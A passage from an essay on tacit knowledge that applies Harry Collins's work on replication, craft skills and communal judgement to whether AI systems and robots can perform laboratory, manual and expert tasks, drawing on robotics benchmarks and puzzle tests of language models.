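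The replication team needed little clarification for 9% of the experiments, some for 40%, a moderate amount for 31%, and a large or extreme amount for 20%. The missing details included which exact product the original researchers had used, how much of it, and when they had taken a measurement. The original authors were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments, but for 32% they were no help at all or didn't reply.

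Zero out of 193 is a striking result, but it measures something narrower than Collins did. Errington and colleagues wanted to follow the original method exactly, so they counted a missing catalogue number as a gap even if any similar product would have worked. The laser builders Collins studied only wanted a laser that worked. Most of the missing details also sound like things the original researchers knew or could have looked up in a notebook.

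Careless writing less easily explains the problems that arose during laboratory work, because by then other scientists had reviewed the plans and the project had asked the original authors to fill the gaps. Still, 67% of the reviewed plans needed changes before the researchers could complete the work, and they could carry out only 41% of those changes. They finished 50 experiments. Skills that the original researchers didn't notice they were using may explain some of the problems, but the cells and animals may also have behaved differently the second time.

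Even a small missing detail can prevent replication. Mina Bissell's breast cancer laboratory in Berkeley and Kornelia Polyak's at Harvard were collaborating, but they could not reproduce each other's results when they sorted human breast cells into types. William Hines and colleagues published the explanation in 2014. According to PBS's *Why Should Scientific Results Be Reproducible?*, the two groups learned only by doing the experiment side by side that one had been stirring its samples vigorously while the other rocked them gently.

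Neither group was hiding anything, and both had good reason to help. More written instructions would have solved the problem only if someone had thought to mention the stirring. Videos of both benches would have shown the difference, but a viewer would still have had to pick it out from all the other differences.

### When nobody knows the right result

The two breast cancer groups could at least see that they disagreed. Deciding who is at fault is much harder when scientists don't know what a correctly performed experiment should find.

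Collins ran into this problem in 1972, when he was comparing the laser builders with physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland had claimed a detection, and others could not confirm it. To know whether a detector worked, physicists had to know whether it should be picking up waves. That depended on whether strong enough waves were reaching the Earth, which they needed a working detector to find out. Weber's supporters could therefore say that the failed repetitions were badly done, and critics could say the same of Weber's experiment.

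Collins calls this circle the experimenters' regress. A successful outcome normally shows that the experimenter has the skill, but it can't when the outcome itself is in dispute. He holds that repetition alone never settles the matter and that scientists get out of the circle by argument and eventual agreement. That may understate what a careful experimenter can do. Physicists can feed a detector an artificial signal of known strength and see whether it responds, which at least rules out a dead instrument. But a determined opponent can still reply that the real signal would look different.

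The regress did not arise for the laser because everyone agreed on what a working laser does. It mostly did not arise for the sapphire measurement either, because mistakes tend to lower Q and very few can raise it. A high reading was therefore good evidence of both the experimenter's skill and the sapphire's quality.

Cancer biology has no single accepted test of whether a replication succeeded, so *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* compares 158 replicated effects with the originals by seven methods. Nosek and Errington (2017), in *Making sense of replications*, ask what it means to repeat a method and which results count as the same. When a replication fails, the original finding may be false, or the second team may lack a skill that the first team never described.

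In *The risk of the replication drive*, Bissell leaned towards missing skill as the explanation for failed replications. Researchers at the drug company Amgen had confirmed only 11% of the important cancer papers they tried to repeat, and Bissell thought the figure might have been much higher if companies had sent people to the original laboratories. That may be true, but nobody can tell from the 11%. A low replication rate is a poor measure of tacit knowledge because missing skill and false findings both lower it.

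The regress also limits how an AI system can learn without being told. A system that controlled a laboratory robot could try many layouts for a TEA laser, check each for a beam and perhaps discover by itself that the lead must be short. It could not practise on Weber's problem in the same way, because nobody could have written a program to score its attempts. The laser is the more useful case for comparing explanations of AI failure, because building one in 1971 relied heavily on tacit knowledge but success was very easy to score.

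### Where AI should make mistakes

Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, apply this history to AI. In their account, new scientific knowledge forms mainly in conversation within small groups of experts, and some of it, though never all, gets written down as the field settles. Language models learn from the writing, so Collins and Thorne expect them to be least reliable about work in its early stages and to improve as the written record becomes more complete.

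Some of Collins and Thorne's evidence comes from the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about whether a game-show contestant should switch doors. ChatGPT failed on an altered version in 2023, but about a year later language models were getting it right. Collins and Thorne attribute the improvement to new human writing about the altered puzzle, or to corrections by hand, rather than to better reasoning. They then invented another variant, and a panel of models answered it starkly differently from a panel of people.

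This is weak support for the prediction, because the models changed between 2023 and 2024 along with the text, and AI systems have since solved mathematical problems that had no written solution. Better reasoning can make up for missing text when the question contains everything needed to answer it, as a puzzle does. It helps much less with the breast cells, because nobody could work out from the two published methods that one group stirred its samples and the other rocked them. A good reasoner could suggest checking how each group handled its samples, but someone would still have to go and observe the difference.

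In laboratory work, a model's mistakes are therefore likely to cluster around new techniques and the habits of particular laboratories. Where the written record omits a detail, the model will probably recommend whatever is normal elsewhere, such as standing a heavy capacitor on the bench. The advice will sound sensible, and nothing in the text will indicate that a detail is missing.

A researcher could test this by choosing old and new techniques that practitioners find equally difficult and asking a model to help outsiders with both. The same model should be used throughout, because newer models have read more and are also better in other ways. If relational knowledge is the problem, the model should do worse on the new techniques, and most of the difference should disappear once it has the notebooks of a laboratory where the technique works. The rival explanation, based on ease of scoring,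 gives no reason to expect a difference if the old and new techniques are equally easy to score. Written biology question sets are a poor substitute because whoever writes the answers must already know the missing detail.

The age of a technique is only a rough guide to how much of it has been written down. By 1974 there was a considerable literature on the TEA laser, and about 13 papers citing the original article appeared every quarter, yet Collins knew of nobody who had built one from the literature alone. More text helps only if it includes the right details. Collins has since described the importance of the capacitor lead in print many times, so a model can pass it on to a beginner. But the group that copied a laser, failed and gave up never found out what was wrong, so it could not add the explanation to the record.

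### Would better records solve the problem?

One objection is that these cases show only that scientists report their work badly. If journals allowed longer descriptions and researchers wrote them more carefully, little of this knowledge might remain tacit.

The best evidence for the objection comes from research on ageing in nematode worms. In 2003, researchers led by David Gems reported that they had been unable to repeat a promising result. According to Fight Aging!'s *Coverage of the Caenorhabditis Intervention Testing Program*, the experience prompted the biologist Gordon Lithgow to join other researchers in standardising how they tested possible anti-ageing compounds. Lithgow's laboratory and those of Monica Driscoll and Patrick Phillips then tried to get the same lifespans from the same worms.

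At first, the laboratories' results differed. American Laboratory's *NAS Calls it Replicability; We Call it Method Transfer* attributes this partly to technicians handling the worms differently and laboratories counting the worms' ages from different starting points. The three scientists then settled on common methods. The University of Oregon's *UO's Phillips featured in Nature commentary and podcast* quotes them as saying that they almost completely removed the systematic differences after more than a year of pilot experiments and discussion "in excruciating detail". In a statement from the Buck Institute, Driscoll credited unprecedented documentation and urged journals to lift their limits on descriptions of methods.

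So careful records can remove most of the disagreement between laboratories, at least for worms. But the three groups could not have written those records on the first day, because each presumably thought its own way of counting a worm's age was too obvious to mention until it encountered a different one. Longer methods sections would immediately fix omissions caused by concealment or lack of space, but they could include unrecognised knowledge only after somebody had noticed it, which in this case took three cooperating laboratories more than a year.

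Few scientists have the money or patience for that. Ordinary replication may have some of the same benefit, because it forces people to ask what they are doing. Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2026), in *Replication after Collins*, observed psychologists repeating earlier studies and found that the process made them reflect on what counts as the same experiment and on the role of skill and experience. Once these things are spelled out, researchers can write them into the method, where a model can learn them.

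The worm project also found variation that better records did not remove. Lithgow, Driscoll and Phillips and their colleagues reported in 2017 that, across 22 strains, agreement was high between the three laboratories but relatively low between individual trials. Differences in skill between laboratories can't explain the variation between trials. Some conditions probably varied from one trial to the next without anyone controlling them, and some experiments would still fail even if an AI system gave perfect advice.

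The objection is therefore largely right about the cause of these failures, and it is consistent with the economists' view that much tacit knowledge is merely uncodified. But the model will go wrong whether a detail is missing because a journal had no space for it or because nobody had noticed it. The cause affects how long the mistakes last. An editor can fix the first kind in an afternoon, but the second may survive for decades, as it did with sapphire.

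Collins suggests an easy addition to published papers, a report of how hard the experiment was. In his made-up example, a team writes that its first success took 17 months and about 165 runs, and that a new sample now takes about seven. Scientists rarely publish such figures because they look like an admission of weakness. The Glasgow group persisted through months of failure only because a week in Moscow had convinced them that the Russians were careful and honest. An AI agent that has read the paper but never met the scientists has much less evidence for judging whether to continue when its tenth run fails. If the paper reported that the first success took 165 runs, the agent could infer that ten failures mean very little.

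## Skill of hand and eye: craft transfer and robots

A Glasgow physicist looked at the band of grease on a sapphire crystal and judged that there was not quite enough. That judgement relied partly on somatic tacit knowledge, the skill of body and senses that bakers and knife makers use all day. Engineers used to transfer this skill to machines by watching an expert and designing hardware to imitate what they saw. More recently, they have recorded people's movements and trained neural networks on the recordings.

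### The baker and the bread machine

The best-known case of the older method comes from a management book, *The Knowledge-Creating Company* (1995) by Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi. In the 1980s the Japanese company Matsushita was developing a home bread maker, but the prototypes didn't knead the dough properly. Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer, apprenticed herself to the head baker of an Osaka hotel known for its excellent bread. She noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. The engineers put ribs inside the machine to reproduce the movement, which improved the bread enough for the machine to sell very well.

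Nonaka and Takeuchi took the story as proof that a company can turn tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge. In their theory, as Gourlay explains in a critique of the evidence for it, the process starts when one person picks up a skill from another without either putting it into words. Tanaka then put the baker's skill into words, and the machine and its manual made it available in people's kitchens. If that is what happened, the baker's knowledge was relational, much like the knowledge that the TEA laser needed a short lead, and a good observer was enough to make it explicit.

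Collins and Ribeiro (2007), in *The bread-making machine*, tested this claim by making bread with and without a machine and comparing what a person has to do in each case. They used a theory of action that Collins had developed with the philosopher Martin Kusch. In this theory, mimeomorphic actions are those that people want to perform the same way every time. A golf swing is an example from Collins and Kusch, cited by DevelopSense, a website on software testing. Polimorphic actions, such as greeting somebody, vary with the occasion and the company. A machine can reproduce a mimeomorphic action by copying the movement, but no single movement would work for a polimorphic one.

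Kneading is enough like a golf swing that the ribs in a bread machine can do it. But a baker also has to adjust to flour that absorbs more water than last week's, and decide what sort of loaf the hotel's guests will want. Collins and Ribeiro concluded that the machine had not captured the baker's skill and relied on its users to make up the difference. Users still have to buy suitable flour, measure it, notice if the loaf hasn't risen, and work out why. Collins calls this help "repair". People do it so often, with machines and with each other, that they easily overlook it.

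This is a good objection to Nonaka and Takeuchi, but it doesn't make the machine a failure, since it did make bread for its owners. Whether a machine can do a task depends on where the task begins and ends. The bread machine could turn measured ingredients into a loaf, but it could not have run the hotel's bakery. For any robot's success rate, we should also ask what people did before the robot started and what they would have had to do if it had gone wrong.

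### What a recording can pass on

Wood, Rust and Horne (2009), in *A tacit understanding*, tried to transfer a craft to people instead of a machine. They worked with traditional makers of custom knives in Sheffield, who found much of their skill difficult to explain. Horne was the "expert learner", the researchers' term for someone who can pick up a new skill with very little instruction. She worked alongside two of the craftsmen while Wood filmed them. She was to describe each technique soon after learning it, before it became so automatic that she stopped noticing how she did it.

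Filming alone was not enough. Transmitting craft's *methods* (2011), a page on the project's blog, mentions bad lighting, difficult sight lines and shifts of attention from one object to another. Horne's presence at the bench gave the camera something to follow. Wood then wrote summaries of the footage, which Horne used to put what she had learned into words. They tested the resulting material on novices and improved it.

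It seems to have worked well. The blog's *conclusion further research* (2011) reports that within a few weeks novices were making "very competent folding knives", some with innovative designs. Some of these novices had only the online resources and an online community to help them.

So people can learn much of a manual craft through a screen, though the community may deserve part of the credit because the learners had somebody to ask. The researchers call their materials "bridges". A film and a good explanation can show a novice what to attempt and what to watch for, but each novice still has to learn how hard to press by practising at the bench, which is presumably why learning took weeks.

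The novices also had a great advantage over any robot. They had spent their lives gripping things and feeling whether parts fitted together, so the website had to supply only what knife makers know and other adults don't. Novices in laboratory trials have the same advantage. A robot also needs what most adults already know, such as how to hold a file, and nobody has had a reason to write a tutorial on that.

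### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's observation about intelligence tests and one-year-olds has become known as Moravec's paradox, which holds that what is easy for people is hard for machines, and vice versa. In *Mind Children* (1988), he attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has built these skills into large parts of the human brain. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old, and people find it hard because they are not yet very good at it. Walking across a cluttered room seems simple only because the brain does it without conscious effort.

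The explanation is plausible, but critics point out that nobody has tested the paradox systematically. A proper test would take a list of tasks compiled without AI in mind and compare how hard each one is for people and for machines. The usual examples, such as chess and walking, are a biased sample because people remember them for the contrast they show. People rarely mention tasks that are easy for both, such as telling whether a light is on, or impossible for both, such as predicting the weather on a given day next year. Including such tasks might make the inverse correlation between human and machine difficulty much weaker than the paradox suggests, or eliminate it.

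Evolution also explains less than it used to about which skills are hard to automate, because engineers no longer have to work out an ancient skill from first principles if a network can learn it from examples. The age of a skill may therefore matter much less than whether anyone has recorded enough examples of it, and few examples of manual skills have been recorded.

### How robots learn to use their hands

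Most training of robots for manual work relies on demonstrations. In an interview for Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a roboticist explains that an operator remotely guides the robot through a task hundreds of times, and that developers then train a model on the recordings. Each recording pairs what the robot's cameras saw at each moment with how the operator moved the robot. The model learns from these pairs to predict the operator's next movement. When the robot later works alone, it looks, makes a short movement and looks again.

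A vision-language-action model also takes an instruction in ordinary language. It usually builds on a network already trained on text and pictures, so it needs fewer demonstrations, and nobody has to show it what a watering can is. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, reports that Google DeepMind can adapt one of its models to an unfamiliar two-armed robot with typically fewer than 200 examples.

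People still have to make these recordings one at a time. Abel (2026) points out in *Google DeepMind presenta Gemini Robotics 2.5* that the internet has far more text for training a chatbot than records of hands gripping screws. Many videos show people doing housework, but they don't contain the motor commands a robot would need to do the same, and a human hand bends differently from a gripper.

Simulated practice is one way to fill the gap. DeepMind used Gemini 4 Argon, its general reasoning model, to build virtual copies of real workplaces and generate thousands of practice runs in them. According to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), Argon also analyzes videos of the robot's failures and suggests causes, and DeepMind can then test a fix in simulation and on a real robot.

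General language models can sometimes control robots without demonstrations of the task. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes, and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. The fifth attempt was remarkably good. This kind of control is slow because the model has to reason between commands and its answers often travel over the internet. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on the method, warns that it may also be less reliable than established robotic systems.

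### Robots at work in November 2026

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced DeepMind's latest vision-language-action model on 10 November. DeepMind had tried it on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, in Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2. The robot had to take jumbled metal brackets out of bins and put them in trays in the sequence the cars on the line would need. A second model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. The success rate was 96%.

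Picking the right part out of a jumble is an achievement, since engineers have traditionally avoided the problem by arranging the parts beforehand. But Abel notes that a human worker makes practically no mistakes at this job, and that a 4% failure rate is serious on a car line. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out that DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long each took or how fast the line was moving. Metal brackets are also among the easiest objects to handle, because they keep their shape.

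DeepMind also tested the model on more than 200 other tasks. These are the success rates that 智东西 reports for seven of them:

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Close the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Take down a hanging mug and put it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Untie a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hang up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
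| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Fold trousers | 0% | 40% |

The size of the improvement is hard to judge. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives a success rate of 32% for that model on a dustpan task, so the zero in the table must come from a different model, robot or version of the task. The new rates are more informative. Tasks with cloth and ribbon are mostly in the lower half, as one would expect if objects that change shape are difficult. But the robot picked up a pastry with tongs every time, even though pastries are easy to crush.

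Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested general language models instead. Each model controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Three of the ten tasks combined reasoning with precise movement: playing a given tune on a toy piano, playing a checkmate on a chessboard and adding a number on an abacus. Three were carrying tasks: a box to a shelf, a dish to a dishwasher and laundry to a washing machine. The other four were fitting a part onto a cart, pouring water through a coffee dripper, watering some plants and walking to a goal.

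A model had five practice attempts at each task, followed by ten scored attempts in new rooms with different lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 61 complete successes in 100 attempts. Claude Fable 5.2 had 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol 41. The overall figures hide enormous differences between tasks:

- Every model walked the robot to its goal in every attempt.
- Most models played the whole tune on the piano in most attempts.
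- GPT-6.2 Astra had a perfect record on the piano, on the abacus and at fitting the part onto the cart.
- All the models together got five dishes into the rack in 90 attempts.
- No model got a single item of laundry into the washing machine.

The last result fits Moravec's paradox, since even toddlers can put things into a washing machine. Walking doesn't fit so well, because it is one of the oldest skills on the list and the only one that every model had mastered.

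A model could keep only the notes and code it had written during its practice attempts, so anything it learned about moving the robot's body had to be written down. A child who practised the piano for an afternoon and kept only her written notes would make little progress. For the models, explicit knowledge was enough for a perfect score on some physical tasks. This supports Collins's suggestion that a robot with quick enough reactions might ride a bicycle by Polanyi's formula, and it means that a skill can be somatic for people without being somatic for a machine.

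Real robots have improved quickly too. The robotics company XDOF tests AI models on 16 tasks with a two-armed robot, with 30 attempts at each. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2%. The newer model also tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt, which no AI had managed before in this test. Earlier models had failed in all 143 valid attempts at unfolding the T-shirt.

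Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines several such benchmarks. On the five it has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% over a year, then to 43% in the next three months. General language models now rank first and second, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots.

Collins's prediction that somatic failures will shrink as machines and practice improve has so far done better than the view that manual skill will be the lasting obstacle. People who hold that view are right that AI systems do worse at manual work than at desk work, since a 43% success rate still leaves most of the tasks unsolved while AI systems have been proving famous theorems. But they also expect the manual failures to be hard to reduce, and the success rate in the test doubled within two months.

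### Touch or training data?

The remaining failures could have at least two causes. Robots may lack the sense of touch that a task requires, or developers may have too few examples of the task. 量子位 notes that robot models tend to be good at simple grasping and placing, but succeed less often when a task involves complicated contact, tools or soft objects. These harder tasks seem to need touch, but useful recordings of them are also scarce, partly because ordinary video doesn't record forces.

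Comparing tasks that differ in only one respect can help separate the two explanations. Humanoid Guide reports that Gemini Robotics 2, using the same five-fingered hand for both tasks, unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but screwed one in in only 36%. The two tasks are probably about equally easy to record, so a shortage of data doesn't obviously account for the gap. A person screwing in a bulb turns it gently until the thread catches, which they feel more than see, and unscrewing has no such moment. The gap is therefore some evidence for the touch explanation. But the robot also has to line the bulb up with the socket when screwing it in, and poor aim would make it fail however sensitive its fingers were.

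The evidence on the other side is stronger. The roboticist interviewed by Scientific American had devised household challenges for humanoids, including putting a key in a lock and spreading peanut butter, that he expected to require force sensing. The company Physical Intelligence did both using cameras alone. "Apparently you just throw more video demonstrations at it, and it works," he said. Perhaps the cameras pick up most of what a person would feel, because the key stops moving when it catches on the lock and the peanut butter piles up in front of the knife. Numb fingers make it hard for people to do up a button, but that shows only that people normally do it by touch, and a robot may be able to do it another way.

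XDOF's results are also evidence against a lack of touch being the main obstacle. A new model doubled the success rate on the same test, and new software can't have given the robot's grippers a sense of touch. If a later model could unfold the T-shirt with the same equipment, the 143 earlier failures can't show that unfolding one requires touch.

A shortage of robot data doesn't fully explain this history either. Playground found no measurable progress on precision tasks between August 2025 and August 2026. Over the next three months, the leading system's odds on those tasks, relative to an older robot model, rose 21-fold. Developers might have collected many recordings in that time, and 未尽研究's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI has rebuilt its humanoid robot laboratory. But Williams connects Astra's success with robots to a jump in its spatial reasoning, which also showed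 in its 3D computer models of houses and car parts. Some robots may have been failing because their models were bad at working out where things were and what to do next, rather than because they lacked a sense or a recording of the task.

The way a model connects to a robot also affects what it can do. In tests before GPT-6 Astra came out, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that handled movement. An evaluator who tested only direct control would have concluded that the models lacked somatic skill, even though they could complete tasks by leaving movement to other software. The controller made up for what the models couldn't do, much as the bread machine's users made up for what the machine couldn't do.

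Laundry remains the most extreme failure, even though a computer can easily check whether the clothes are in the drum. This doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that AI does well at whatever a computer can score, because five practice attempts are very few compared with the practice models get in mathematics. The failure can't come from a general inability to handle cloth, since GPT-6.2 Astra unfolded XDOF's T-shirt and Gemini Robotics 2.5 hung up cardigans. It may have more to do with the simulated hands, or with collecting several soft objects from a chair and getting them all through a small door.

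未尽研究 argues that companies specialising in robot models need to turn to touch data and knowledge of particular industries, now that general models are overtaking them. If they collect enough touch data, they could run an experiment that would largely settle whether robots fail because they lack touch or because they have seen too few demonstrations. They would train the same network on the same robot with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 demonstrations of a task, once with signals from touch sensors and once without. If the robot without touch stopped improving while the other kept improving, it would be missing something that no number of recordings could replace. If both kept improving and ended up equally good, the problem would be a shortage of demonstrations.

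Another test requires no model training. A skilled person controls the robot remotely, seeing only its camera images, and tries to screw in the light bulb. If the person succeeds nearly every time, the robot's hand and cameras are good enough for the job, and the model has yet to learn how to use them. If the person also fails two times out of three, the engineers should work on the hand or its sensors first, because otherwise they would have few good demonstrations to record.

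## Judgement that belongs to a community

Robots are getting better at manual work, as Collins expected. He also made the riskier prediction that machines will keep failing at tasks that need collective tacit knowledge, the judgement people acquire by living in a community. Collins thinks human intelligence is "property of societies, not individuals". On this view, engineers can improve a robot's hands but have no way to make it a member of a society, so it can't acquire that judgement.

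### Salutes and greetings

The prediction depends on the difference between mimeomorphic actions, which a machine can reproduce by copying a movement, and polimorphic ones, which vary with the occasion. In Collins and Thorne's examples, a soldier salutes by repeating the right movement, but people greet each other with a nod, a hug or an insult, and a hug that pleases a sister would alarm a bank manager. Someone who repeats the same greeting everywhere will sometimes seem hostile, mad or foreign. Collins and Thorne accept that even saluting rests on tacit knowledge, but machines can copy a salute because the soldier is already trying to move like a machine.

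The distinction explains why a machine with one stored movement can't greet people properly, but it doesn't rule out a language model doing so, because the model's output depends on everything in the prompt. A chatbot that knows who is writing to whom will open a letter to a sister differently from a letter to a bank manager. It is more likely to go wrong if it isn't given the relevant context, or if nobody has recorded examples of what people do in that context.

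### How physicists ignore a paper

Collins and Thorne's main example of such context comes from Collins's 2014 study *Rejecting knowledge claims*. In late 2010 a physicist at an established university (pseudonym John Clapham) sent Collins a paper arguing that the billion-dollar effort to detect gravitational waves was bound to fail. The detectors pass laser light through a vacuum, and the paper claimed that there would be no effect to measure unless the light travelled through a material. Collins emailed the paper to a dozen gravitational-wave scientists and asked what they would do with it.

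Of the ten who replied, none had heard of the paper, one had heard of Clapham, and two had heard of the journal. One remarked that "this man knows how to write a scientific paper", but none intended to study it further. Detectors of the kind Clapham had dismissed later found gravitational waves, so they lost nothing by not studying the paper.

Collins drew up a list of eight reasons for ignoring the paper. He supplied the first from his own understanding of how science works, and the others came from the replies:

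1. Their training had directed their attention to other work.
2. Something about the style was wrong.
3. They had never heard of the journal.
4. They had never heard of the author.
5. They had never come across this paper or similar ones by him.
6. He had few scientific accomplishments.
7. The journal's authors mostly cited themselves and one another.
8. Attacks on relativity were past their "sell-by date".

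Only one of the ten said he could reject the paper on purely technical grounds, because his own earlier calculations disagreed with it. Collins points out that those calculations relied on the assumptions Clapham was challenging.

Collins could use only the last reason on the list, although most of it looks like information that anyone could find. Not having heard of a journal is a reason to distrust it only for someone who would have heard of a good one. Collins had never heard of the journal, the author or the paper either, but even after studying these physicists since 1972, he couldn't tell whether that meant anything. There is also no rule for how much self-citation is too much, and one respondent noted that Clapham's rate was similar to Collins's own. An experienced physicist from another field searched for Clapham online and saw "no obvious red flags".

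A reader who has the papers but not this background can badly misjudge the state of a scientific debate. In 1999 the South African president, Thabo Mbeki, urged members of parliament to read the "huge volume of literature" on the internet about the dangers of AZT, a drug that reduces the risk of a mother passing HIV to her baby. According to Collins, mainstream scientists almost entirely agreed by then about using it briefly in pregnancy, but a few outsiders were still publishing in fringe journals, which made the question look unsettled.

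Collins and Thorne think language models are in a similar position to Mbeki. Models have the papers but take no part in the conversations in which specialists decide what to ignore. This is plausible, but Collins and Thorne infer it from how models learn and don't report asking any model about Clapham's paper. Some of their own evidence suggests otherwise. They asked a panel of models whether vaccines cause autism, and every model said no, although many people have written the opposite. Collins and Thorne attribute this to the consensus in print or to corrections by developers. Under either explanation, the models correctly treated the dispute as settled.

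A model can also learn from physicists' reference lists that they never cite a particular author, and some of Collins's respondents had themselves looked Clapham up on the web. Collins and Thorne reply that judging by such statistics would exclude every radical new idea. But the physicists took the same risk, and two of them said they knew they might be missing an important insight. The treatment of Joseph Weber, whose disputed detection claim had started the field, supports Collins and Thorne better. Because of his reputation, physicists twice gave his later unorthodox ideas a proper hearing, but in 1996 they ignored another of his papers. Anyone judging by his publication record would probably have expected that paper to get a hearing too.

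Models are therefore most likely to misjudge a new claim that specialists have dismissed in conversation but not in writing. A laboratory could close even this gap by recording its meetings and giving a model the transcripts. Collins and Thorne expect that models will soon be able to learn from speech. They warn that developers could not control so much speech the way scientists control who takes part in their discussions. They also think a model placed among gravitational-wave physicists would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics, which Collins also lacked after 45 years with them.

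### Goats after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne credit new human writing for models' progress on the altered Monty Hall problem, and they make the same claim about AI in general: "LLMs seem to be getting cleverer only because humans are getting cleverer".

In the standard version of the Monty Hall problem, a contestant chooses one of three doors, knowing that one hides a car and the other two hide goats. The host opens a different door, always one with a goat, and offers the contestant the chance to switch to the remaining door. The contestant should switch, because the first door still has a 1/3 chance of hiding the car and the other closed door therefore has a 2/3 chance. ChatGPT answered this correctly in 2023, but Colin Fraser showed in a Medium post that it gave the same advice when told that the doors were made of glass and the contestant could look through them. Later models took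 the glass into account.

In April 2025 Collins and Thorne tried a new version, in which the players were the few survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 models they asked recommended switching, and none considered that a survivor might prefer a goat. A player who wants a goat should stick with the first box, which has a 2/3 chance of containing one. Fourteen people also replied. Collins and Thorne discarded two replies that gave no explanation and two that disputed the standard solution. The other ten all raised the possibility that a goat would now be worth more than a car.

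The difference is large even if we count all four discarded replies against the human panel. But Collins and Thorne had first explained the standard puzzle and its solution to the people, which may have hinted that the answer was different this time. The models received only the question. The people also weren't better at every part of the problem, since two of the ten gave the odds as 50:50.

The models also probably had the knowledge they needed, since plenty of books mention that goats give milk and that cars need petrol. Collins and Thorne describe another possible cause, which they call overshadowing, in which a model gives the usual answer to a famous puzzle despite a change in the question, because people have written so much about the original. GPT-4o was given a version of Schrödinger's thought experiment in which the cat was already dead when it went into the box, and it still put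 the chance of finding the cat alive at 50%. They accept that overshadowing might describe their apocalypse result too. If it does, the result is weak evidence about tacit knowledge, because a lack of tacit knowledge should cause mistakes where people have written too little, not too much.

Collins and Thorne expected models to handle the apocalypse within a year or two of their April 2026 article, because by then people would have discussed it. This claim is hard to refute, because they could explain a new model's success or failure by whether the answer had reached the text yet. A fairer test would give each new model a twist that nobody has published. Collins once tried something close to this, with a version in which nobody could see through the doors but the goats left droppings as they went in. ChatGPT gave the right answer. He and Thorne call this "a puzzle", and their theory has trouble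 explaining it, since it seems unlikely that anyone had already written about that version.

They accept that better design and training can improve models, and say their argument concerns a class of apparent improvements. That weaker claim is reasonable, but a forecaster can't use it to identify which improvements belong to the class.

### Thirteen kinds of failure

Collins and Thorne extended their diagnosis in a June 2026 paper with Paul Newbury and Robert Evans. According to Cardiff Metropolitan University's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026), the paper describes 13 weaknesses and traces them to how models acquire knowledge. Three concern reflexivity, which includes judging how much one knows before making a claim. Four concern how models interact with people, and six are simple technical mistakes.

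The four researchers argue that people develop a "classroom sensibility" from an early age. Children learn facts at school, but they also learn when evidence is good enough and when to admit that they don't know. Models instead have a "response imperative", a tendency to answer whether or not they have a reliable basis.

The list is more useful for describing failures than for predicting them, because it sorts mistakes that models had already made. Developers may also be able to fix the technical mistakes without giving a model anything like an upbringing. Even the response imperative may have a simpler cause, since training will push a model towards answering if graders prefer a confident answer to an admission of ignorance. If the tendency disappeared when developers rewarded admissions of ignorance instead, it would be hard to attribute to the lack of a childhood.

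### Problems with no written solution

Collins and Thorne write that models fail as soon as people ask new kinds of questions that nobody has discussed in writing. The mathematics of 2026 is strong evidence against this, because AI systems solved famous open problems that year. The systems could learn techniques from earlier papers, as any mathematician does, but nobody had written down the solutions, so changes in human writing can't explain that success.

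Collins and Thorne make an exception for fields with settled rules, and Collins had stated it well before these results. Collins, Shrager and colleagues (2023), in *Hypernormal science and its significance*, call a field hypernormal when its members agree so completely about assumptions and methods that they have almost nothing left to dispute. Scientists in such a field can exchange results as plain information. Their main example is parts of molecular biology. Jeff Shrager, who had trained in computer science and psychology, studied the subject from textbooks on his commute, joined a laboratory and contributed to a publication after about a year. Critics questioned one choice in the design of his experiment, but none doubted his skill in carrying it out.

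The same article lists chess, Go and "solving mathematical problems" as narrow areas in which a machine's success is little evidence of its general intelligence. Collins and Thorne repeat the point in 2026, writing that they see no reason why machines that can practise far more than people should not contribute to research in a hypernormal field. The exception was therefore not invented after the fact.

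How much it covers is less clear. By Collins and colleagues' test, a field is hypernormal if anyone in it can do anyone else's practical work with minimal preparation. Research mathematics fails this test badly, since a number theorist can't take over a geometer's work at short notice. Collins and Thorne also describe hypernormal research as solving large numbers of set puzzles, limited by time and resources and not by any need for creativity. That description fits poorly with problems that very creative people had failed to solve for decades.

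Mathematicians do share a standard for a correct proof, and it is so explicit that a computer can check whether a proof meets it. Collins's exception would cover mathematics if it applied to every field where people agree on what counts as success. But it would then also cover building a TEA laser, which took a great deal of tacit knowledge even though success was easy to score. An exception that broad becomes the rival theory that AI does well at whatever is easy to score.

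Collins and Thorne write that any field in which computers produce new knowledge "must be close to being hypernormal". This is circular because it infers the state of the field from the computers' success, and such reasoning makes tacitness useless as a predictor. To avoid it, someone would have to rate how much a field's practitioners agree and how interchangeable their skills are before anyone used AI systems in it.

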